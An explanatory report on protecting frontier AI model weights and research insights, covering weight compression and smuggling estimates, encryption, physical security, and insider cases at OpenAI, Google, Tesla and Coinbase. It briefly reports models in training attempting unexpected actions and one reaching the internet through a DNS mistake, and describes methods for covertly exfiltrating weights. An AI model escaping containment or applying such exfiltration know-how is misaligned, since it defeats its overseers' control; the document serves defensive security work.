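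Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. These times are a useful guide to how quickly a developer might respond to weight theft, although nobody was stealing weights in this case. In 18 minutes, a thief could send about 1 per cent of the compressed trillion-parameter model at 10 megabits per second, or all of it at 1 gigabit per second.

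Signs of weight theft include long transfers just below the alarm threshold, unusually many DNS requests, and more outgoing data than the answers sent to users can account for.

### How far a thief could compress a model

Brown and colleagues tested how small a thief could make a model. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to be fast and work without repair. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy if he can repair it later on his own machines.

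The researchers split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. To repair the model, they rebuilt the weights and trained it further. They tested two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

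| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 times | 70.5% | 48.5% |

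The paper's headline figure of 16 times refers to the 1.15-bit result, which is a 13.9-fold reduction from 16 bits. At 13.9-fold compression, the trillion-parameter model would take 19 minutes or 32 hours to send, instead of 17 minutes or 28 hours. The size of the model before compression matters more than this difference. Companies often run versions two or four times smaller than the original, and the method's output is only about 3.5 times smaller than a 4-bit version. A thief who finds such a version on a server therefore has much less to gain from further compression.

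The repair took very little training data. The smaller model needed one billion tokens of text, about 0.014 per cent of its original training data. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed copy.

It is much less clear that a frontier model could be compressed as far. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 percentage points at its smallest size, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink by a factor of 160. But they measured only how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals, not what it could still do. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of whether a model can still write complex software, which may be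 what a buyer wants. A developer would be prudent to assume that a thief can compress its model by a factor of about 16, but the figure of 160 is speculative.

### Smuggling weights out in a model's answers

An attacker who has taken over a server may be unable to send files from it, because the developer inspects all outgoing traffic. He could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to customer accounts that he controls. Brown and colleagues estimate how many days this would take:

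T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. If p is the chance of detection on any one day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

For a model about the size of GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in a tenth of the output. Their assumptions give these times:

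| What each account receives daily | Full model | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

In the text-only case, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent. The paper assumes that he has 200,000 accounts and that the developer has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting him each day, and both assumptions favour him. With about 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's accusation of distillation, the compressed theft would take more than four years. If the developer had a 1 per cent chance of detecting him each day, he would succeed only 15 per cent of the time, even with 200,000 accounts. The estimate also leaves out the extra attention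 that heavy use of the accounts might attract.

The type of output matters even more than compression. A developer can reduce the risk by producing images, speech and video on separate machines and letting the server that holds the main model send them only text. This takes extra engineering and may slow answers. It fails if someone later gives the main server a fast connection of its own, so a sudden rise in traffic between the machines deserves investigation.

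Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights. One was training a model to be harder to compress, but this made the compressed copy only 3 to 10 per cent larger, which would add at most about three hours to the 28-hour theft. Another was rearranging the weights at intervals without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found that an attacker could largely undo this for a single layer with standard mathematics, but that recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

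The most promising change was a watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where the developer made the copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it after brief further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. If investigators obtained a stolen copy, the watermark could show which server it came from and so help them find the insider or hacker whom a sponsor had paid. But a watermark can't prevent a theft, and a careful buyer would keep the copy on his own machines, where investigators would have trouble getting it.

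### Encrypting weights while the model runs

A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Anyone who controls the server's operating system, such as a hacker or a cloud company's administrator, can then read the weights from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted during processing, so the machine's operator cannot read it. The server's chip produces a signed report of the software the server is running. A separate key server checks this report and releases the key for decrypting the weights only if the software is an approved version.

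RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the strategic next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it wasn't ready for regular use. In *AI Security Priorities*, leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked its adoption fourth among the most important tasks in the field. They ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, meaning a sealed device that would run the model without ever letting the weights out.

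Engineers take longer to find faults on such systems because they can't freely inspect the memory. Every software update also needs approval before the key server will accept it, and encryption can slow data transfer between chips.

The protection depends on the approved software, because the hardware will run that software even if it has a flaw that lets a user copy the weights. A bribed engineer might get a harmful version approved, so each approval should require two people. Someone with physical access may also be able to attack the chip or learn secrets from its timing and power use. Security staff should treat it as an emergency if the key server releases a key to an unknown machine, or if someone has turned off the encryption to fix a problem and left it off.

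### Data centres, hardware and hosting partners

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop a technician from walking out with a disk. RAND's benchmarks call for guarded or locked data centres, logs of every visitor, and regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices. The searches matter because spying equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A sponsor who can't hire a skilled hacker might instead pay a cleaner to plug one in.

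These rules delay repairs because visiting engineers must wait for an escort and leave their own devices outside. Guards may also stop checking people they see every day. A missing disk, an unlogged visit, or a server that restarted for no known reason may be the only trace of an intruder.

Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. Some chips can check, each time they start, that their basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, which helps against changes made in transit. This check does not help if the attacker has corrupted the manufacturer or stolen its signing key. A developer can buy from vetted suppliers and compare each delivery with its order, but this limits its choice and may slow the growth of its computing power. RAND's benchmark for SL3 also covers suppliers of ordinary equipment such as air conditioners.

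Developers rarely own all the buildings where their models run. A cloud company that hosts a model has its own administrators, guards and subcontractors, and a sponsor could bribe any of them. The contract should require the host to match the developer's own security, report incidents quickly and allow inspections. The developer should also keep the encryption keys, so that it can cut off the host's access. Even then, it can't recall a copy that has already leaked, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

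The safest choice is to give the newest models to as few hosts as possible, though customers far from those sites will get slower answers and the developer may run short of capacity. If a host refuses an inspection or can't say which of its employees entered the server room, the developer should assume that the weights there are less safe than the copies it keeps itself.

### What developers say they have built

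Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the security part had more than 100 controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights, stricter checks on software changes, and a rule that staff computers could run only approved programs. Anthropic also announced limits on how fast data can leave its systems (egress limits), which it called preliminary. It did not publish the permitted speed, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take.

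OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) promises "comprehensive security measures" in the company's infrastructure, a promise too general to check. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, is more specific, listing encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access, and outgoing connections restricted by default. It does not mention encryption while a model runs, though OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive.

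In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI separated its riskier research work from the internet and from other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might contain flaws and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. The company said that breaking into one job or service should no longer be enough to reach the internet. About a month later, a model in training reached the internet through the DNS mistake.

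OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training models without live internet access. Network barriers cut off the whole cluster, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to get out. According to IT之家, the company can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures would also hinder a human thief, but they apply to research. Once employees use a model for practical work, they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring, and the copies that serve staff and customers remain on connected systems.

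### What outsiders have verified

No one outside the companies has publicly confirmed most of these statements. OpenAI cites two kinds of independent assessment. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, outside auditors check whether the controls a company has described worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how a company manages information security. Both are useful evidence that OpenAI follows its own procedures, but neither shows that OpenAI could stop a hired gang from stealing a model. The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins add little evidence, because the claim that the intruders reached no weights comes mainly from the developers.

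According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, OpenAI announced on 3 November that it would more than quadruple its rewards to outside testers for critical flaws and pay up to $172,000 for exceptional findings. A skilled criminal might still earn more from a sponsor, and the rewards do little to show whether an employee with authorized access could copy a model.

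By December 2026, neither company appeared to have published an outside test of its egress limits. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a thief who knew the exact cap could plan around it. But developers could still tell an independent auditor how many people can read the weights, how long a full copy would take to leave at the permitted speed, and how long the security team takes to stop a transfer. The auditor could then say publicly whether the team would be fast enough, without revealing the figures.

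## Protecting research knowledge and private meetings

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect insights, because some fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. They say, for example, that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

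Insights also aren't kept in a single file that a developer could lock away. A thief who wants a training recipe can copy the code, photograph an internal document or get a researcher to talk about it. Some insights are safer because they are complicated. Nobody can memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, though a hacker could still copy it.

### RAND's levels for insights

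In July 2026 RAND published an extension of its security levels from model weights to research insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security, and listed 44 ways to obtain insights. These fall into the same nine categories as RAND's 38 methods of stealing weights. Ten are ordinary hacking methods, which make up four of the categories. Seven involve recruiting, pressuring or questioning people, nine involve eavesdropping or access to networks and devices, and nine involve physical entry. Another five are specific to AI software, and four go through suppliers.

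Six methods are new to the list. An attacker can draw information out of staff in conversation, get it from former employees, watch a building from outside, watch or listen inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. They can also tamper with training data so that a model later reveals secrets. A hidden microphone can be enough to steal research insights, though it would be at most one step in stealing model weights.

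The experts considered human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal information, the most serious threat. This is the judgement of a small group rather than a count of actual thefts, but it is plausible because employees know the research and attend the private meetings.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and assumes suitable protection for the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

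| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures added for insights | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders | Very small |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; encrypted devices and messages; security training; a set procedure for leavers | Small |
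| ISL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Sensitivity labels; lists of who may see each area of research; no personal devices or removable storage; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Isolated networks; separate encryption for each area; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms; limits on travel and publication | Severe |
| ISL5 | Possibly most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Nobody works in more than one of the most secret areas; government-style vetting; no remote work; separate suppliers for separate areas | Security comes before keeping research running |

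The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into separate areas and letting people see only the ones they need for their work. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. At ISL3 the developer writes down the boundaries and enforces them through its login systems, and at ISL4 encryption keeps the areas apart.

### Who can read the code

OpenAI has kept most of its code in a single shared store, the Monorepo that Hacktron's researchers entered in July 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, whose report NDTV carried, that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. A shared store lets engineers reuse each other's work and repair a common component once instead of in many places. The store's size and complexity may also have deterred some intruders, but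 AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

Some employees complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about its security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Several came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

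OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It also said the shared store lacks critical details of its models. Most of the critics are anonymous, and some of what they describe may be out of date, since one critic agreed with OpenAI that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI and its critics still disagree about how much a competitor could learn from the shared store, and no independent reviewer has published an answer.

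Limiting which projects each engineer can read could make research harder to steal. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1,000 engineers and 20 research projects, and every engineer can read all of them. A sponsor who wants to know about one project can bribe any of the 1,000, and a hacker who steals any engineer's password gets all 20 projects. If each engineer could read only two projects, and the developer spread them evenly, about 100 people could read any one project. A password stolen at random would expose the project the sponsor wants only a tenth of the time, and the sponsor would have to bribe at least ten engineers to obtain all 20.

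Companies can't completely separate access by project, because executives and the engineers who maintain the code repository often need to see several projects. This makes them obvious people to bribe or hack. The developer can reduce the number of people with such broad access by letting engineers use a component without reading its source code, and by ending access automatically when a project finishes. It should also check whether staff are pasting restricted documents into company-wide chats, as people tend to do when getting permission takes too long.

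Only some insights are worth restricting. Outsiders can work out certain methods from a model's behaviour, and competitors may discover others within weeks. A developer gains most by restricting methods that outsiders can't observe, that would work in many different models and that a competitor would need a long time to rediscover.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It had probably been there for two days, according to the criminal complaint, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device*. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, and dealings with governments and business partners.

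According to the Israeli news site Kikar's account of the complaint, a camera installed in the room filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer, looking behind the television on 5 October, after the discovery. Other footage showed him near the room eight times in September. He had no authority to take part in meetings there. The account also says that he left a bag unattended in another room on 5 October, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder.

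OpenAI said its own AI models had helped trace the device to the employee who planted it, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal*. OpenAI did not explain how in its brief statement, so the footage and the bag are more useful public evidence. The company fired Alfozan and referred the case to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

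Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They later said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions more than 160 hours of audio. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and a foreign government. If so, he started well before 28 September, when, according to the complaint, he probably installed the device behind the television. OpenAI would then have found that device quickly but missed weeks of earlier recording.

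Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan used AI to transcribe the recordings, sorted the transcripts by date and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox. According to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, prosecutors found photographs of a confidential partnership document on his phone.

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen, and his reported contacts with Saudi officials have led to suspicions of espionage. Prosecutors say he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI venture in the kingdom. They say he was also in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. He allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for information about OpenAI's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI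 company.

Some of these contacts could be innocent. The Financial Times described Alfozan as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and reported that he had hosted a round-table discussion that Alswaha attended. The court filing doesn't say that the royal told Alfozan to record anyone, and a job offer would explain many of the royal's messages. It wouldn't explain why Alfozan recorded meetings, if he did.

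Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers describe him as merely an overly curious tinkerer and say the government has shown no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. One of the lawyers, David Rizk, expects "most or all of the government's concerns" to prove illusory, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

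In October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan because he might flee, noting that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay his entire bail. But in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing, a prosecutor said there was trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That is compatible with Tse's remark, because possessing such material doesn't prove that Alfozan meant to give it to anyone.

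The next day, prosecutors asked a judge to send him back to jail, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to leave the country. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing would take place on 3 December. His lawyer responded that he was complying with every condition of his release and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). His trial was due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers planned to ask for a delay.

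No one has proven that a sponsor paid or directed Alfozan, and the charge against him doesn't require a sponsor. The case is still useful to defenders because, if the allegations are true, an employee with no special access to model weights was able to record dozens of confidential meetings.

### What search tools and AI assistants reveal

Alfozan's alleged questions to the internal AI tool began on 17 August, more than a month before OpenAI found the device. According to Kikar, he asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings were scheduled in a particular room that day. A security team has reason to look more closely when an engineer repeatedly asks about executives' meetings that he has no part in, though a single such question means little because someone organising a meeting might ask something similar.

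An assistant can also defeat compartments by accident. Suppose a company gives its coding assistant access to all its documents so that it can answer any question. A researcher who can't open a restricted project's files may learn what is in them by asking for a summary. The assistant should therefore search only the documents, calendars and old chat messages that the person asking is allowed to read. This restriction makes it less helpful, because the best answer may be in a document the researcher can't see.

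File permissions aren't enough to protect research knowledge once a developer has trained a model on the files, because the model may repeat what it learned to anyone who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that developers control which insights go into training data, starting at ISL2. At ISL4 they would ban coding assistants that run on outside companies' machines. Engineers who rely on those assistants would lose a lot unless their own company's models are just as good.

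The developer should also record the questions staff ask these tools. Staff may object to being monitored, and an alert for every mention of an executive would produce far too many false alarms. The developer would reduce both problems by reviewing unusual patterns instead and requiring a second person's approval before anyone reads an individual's questions.

### Inspecting rooms

Frequent inspections limit how long a hidden device can record. If someone installs a device at a random time and inspections always find it, it stays in place for an average of three and a half days with weekly inspections and about fifteen days with monthly ones. But an insider who knows the schedule can remove the device before an inspection. Inspections should therefore happen at irregular times, with an extra one just before the most sensitive meetings.

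A list and photographs of a meeting room's equipment help inspectors notice an extra item, and a room with little furniture and few electronic devices is quicker to check. Locks and entry records matter too, because cleaners, repair staff and employees from other teams may all have a reason to come in. Inspecting an empty room can't reveal a recorder that someone brings to a meeting and takes away afterwards, so the most sensitive meetings need a rule that everyone leaves phones, watches and laptops outside. People will resent the rule if the company applies it to routine meetings as well.

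According to the complaint, someone was able to enter an executive room at OpenAI and install the device two days before it was found. A lock that admitted only the people invited to each meeting might have prevented this, though executives would have to plan their meetings in advance. The calendar should also hide each meeting's subject and guest list from people who aren't invited, since an attacker could use them to choose which room to enter.

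The experts RAND consulted disagreed about more expensive protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals. Those with a background in ordinary computer security doubted it was worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought it was essential against states. A developer defending against hired criminals would probably do better to start with locks, inspections and a ban on devices, which cost much less.

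When inspectors find a device, removing it at once may warn the person who planted it. OpenAI's case shows the value of watching the room first. While the security team watches, the company has to quietly move meetings elsewhere so that the device doesn't keep collecting secrets.

### What staff say in public

Researchers can reveal an insight without describing it. If one of them tells a friend at a conference that her team "gave up on that approach last spring", a competitor who hears this may save months of failed experiments. Some listeners steer a conversation towards what they want to know, perhaps by making a wrong claim that an expert will want to correct. A person hired to do this does not have to break into anything, and the researcher may never realise what she gave away.

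A short list of forbidden subjects is more practical than a ban on discussing work at all, which would be impossible to follow and would make staff look evasive to people they might want to recruit. The list could include unpublished results, failed experiments, the size of training runs and the methods planned for the next model. Staff also need someone who can quickly approve a paper or a talk, because researchers will avoid a reviewer who takes a month. Staff should report strangers who press them for details, even if they revealed nothing.

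At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add reviews of publications and rules for social media. They also suggest "canary traps", in which a company gives slightly different versions of a document to different people. If one version leaks, its wording shows whose copy it came from, which can help to find an insider. Harmless differences in wording are safer than false technical details, which could mislead honest researchers.

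### When staff leave for a rival

A researcher who joins a competitor takes her knowledge with her, and California law makes it very hard for a company to forbid the move. Courts have also made it hard to hold the new employer responsible. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over staff it had lost, but a judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because the allegations concerned the conduct of eight former employees and not "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Law360's *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

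The judge dismissed an amended version of xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in June and did not allow xAI another attempt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A developer can still sue a former employee who takes files, but it can't count on a court to stop a competitor from using what new staff remember.

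An AI developer has more control over files and accounts. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that an engineer, Chang Liu, never returned his company laptop when he left for OpenAI, and that a friend at Apple kept sharing internal information with him, according to Fortune (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when Apple filed them in July 2026. Whether or not Apple is right, a developer should collect every device before a departing employee's last day ends and tell close colleagues that the person can no longer receive confidential information.

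When someone leaves, the developer needs to close their accounts immediately, including those on suppliers' systems, shared documents and group chats. This is among the cheapest protections available. Security staff should then check for unusual downloads in the weeks before the person left.

Nothing can remove what a departing researcher remembers, but some of it soon loses its value. A developer can pay a senior researcher to spend her notice period away from current projects, so that her knowledge is a few months old when she starts her new job. This is expensive, and the developer loses her help in handing over unfinished work.

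### Whether secrecy is worth the cost

AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts researchers and leads to new ideas. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring project may repeat its failed experiments or miss a result that would solve her problem. At ISL5 this lack of access becomes a serious obstacle, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

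Secrecy can also make models less safe. To understand why a model behaves badly, safety researchers need to know how it was trained, and staff who never see a risky project can't warn anyone about it. Outside researchers have even less chance of checking a developer's claims. But it is hard to publish safety work without giving away something useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and a better product. If its inventors had kept it secret, competitors' models might have been harder to control.

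One argument for keeping AI research methods secret is their value. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, competed with leading American models on several tests while apparently using about a tenth of the computing power, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to better algorithms. The comparison needs some care because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for computing covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Still, a competitor that obtained such methods could save a great deal of money. Some methods also let small groups add dangerous abilities to free models, so their release could harm people far beyond the company that invented them.

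The RAND experts mostly agreed that security was needed and that strong security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's insights justified the expense. Insights differ so much in value that a single rule for all research would be a mistake. A developer can apply ISL3 to the few methods that would help a competitor most, share other work freely inside the company, and publish safety findings unless they reveal one of those methods.

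Safety researchers should be able to see into restricted projects when they need to, and the company should record what they read. This access gives a sponsor more people to bribe, but keeping safety researchers out would leave fewer people able to notice a dangerous model. If researchers regularly wait weeks for access, or find that another team solved the same problem months ago, the company has probably restricted too much.

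## Staff who are bribed, pressured or planted

A sponsor who can't break through a developer's defences may use an insider instead. He can recruit an employee, usually with money, or coerce one, for example by threatening to harm relatives or reveal damaging information. He can also get his own agent hired.

Bribery, coercion and planted staff each need a different defence. A background check may expose an agent with a false identity, but it can't predict which honest engineer will be in debt three years later. A coerced employee is a victim, and may come forward if the company offers real help. Bribery can also lead to coercion, because an engineer who accepts a small fee for seemingly harmless "market research" has given the payer something to blackmail her with.

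Some insiders steal on their own initiative. Peter Williams, who stole exploits from the defence company L3Harris, found a buyer himself, and Linwei Ding took Google's files while planning his own career in China.

### The bribes at Tesla and Coinbase

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada whom he had met years before. He then flew to the United States on a tourist visa and met the man repeatedly. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), he promised the employee $1 million to install malware on the company's network. His gang planned to copy Tesla's data and threaten to publish it. Fortune (2020) reports that the gang hoped for a ransom of $4 million, so it was apparently ready to give the employee a quarter of it. *Failed Tesla hack ends in Russian's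 expulsion* (2021), an Associated Press story in the Butler Eagle, puts the offer at $500,000, possibly because the gang raised it from that figure during the talks.

The employee told Tesla, which promptly contacted the FBI, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Agents monitored some of the later discussions and arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles as he tried to leave the country. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 10 months, nearly all of which he had already served. He also had to pay Tesla about $14,825 for the time its staff spent on the case.

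The criminals who attacked Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, paid several customer support workers outside the United States to copy customers' details. On 11 May 2025 they demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused, and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. Fortune (2025) reported Coinbase's estimate that repairs and refunds to customers would cost between $180 million and $400 million, although the theft affected fewer than 1 per cent of its monthly users. Paying the ransom might not have avoided that cost, because Coinbase could not have checked whether the criminals had deleted their copies.

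The bribes were probably small by comparison. The support workers earned less than $5,000 a year, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry. A criminal could therefore offer them two years' pay for under $10,000.

Coinbase had also seen warning signs in earlier months, when it caught support staff opening records improperly and dismissed them, according to Paganini's *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (2025). The company concluded that these incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the ransom demand. A notice to state authorities dated the breach to 26 December 2024, more than four months before the demand. If Coinbase had asked the first dismissed workers who was paying them, it might have learned of the campaign much sooner. In December 2025 its chief executive announced that police in India had arrested a former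 support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

### Twitter and Google

While working for Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2022 a jury found him guilty and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, Mint reports. A government would pay for this information because it could help identify and punish the critics, though it was worth little to a competing company. An AI developer that stores users' private conversations holds similar material, and the staff who can read it may not think of themselves as likely targets.

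Ding's case is closer to AI developers' main worry. He joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer for roughly $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding later founded a company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

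Google had guards, cameras and door passes, limited sensitive files to staff whose work required them, and used software to log and check data leaving its network. But Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the files. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

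Google first noticed an upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which means he did so after signing the statement.

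On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his older network activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January, the day before his flight.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient. Ding must also pay Google more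 than $189,000.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan.

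No court has found that anyone paid Ding to steal, but his case shows how a competitor could recruit an insider without offering a bribe. A senior title and a share of the company give an engineer a strong reason to bring useful files, even if the new employer never asks for them.

### Workers with false identities

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in foreign companies under false or stolen names. Most do ordinary remote work and send their wages home, which helps the government evade sanctions. They often rely on helpers in the country where they claim to live. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept company laptops in her house so that North Korean workers could control them from abroad and appear to be in the United States. The scheme reached 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

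In January 2025 the FBI warned that some North Korean workers had copied their employers' code and demanded money to keep it private, even though a worker who wants wages has a reason to keep quiet and do the job. A worker inside an AI developer could also sell his access to a gang.

KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff in security, hired a North Korean as a software engineer in 2024. He used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph, and passed four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the identity's real owner had a clean record. When his laptop arrived, someone began loading malicious software onto it, and the security team cut off the laptop within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said he had obtained no data, partly because new employees had little access.

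There is much less public evidence of coercion. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) describes the risk of authoritarian governments pressuring their citizens abroad into spying, but gives no example from an AI company. Victims have good reason to stay silent, since speaking up could end their careers or endanger their relatives.

### Why some attempts failed

The criminals who targeted Tesla depended on one employee, and he reported them. They were asking him to do something plainly criminal, and their recruiter had travelled to a country where police could arrest him. Those who targeted Coinbase could stay abroad and approach many poorly paid workers. Each worker had only to copy records he could already open, and if one refused, the criminals could try another.

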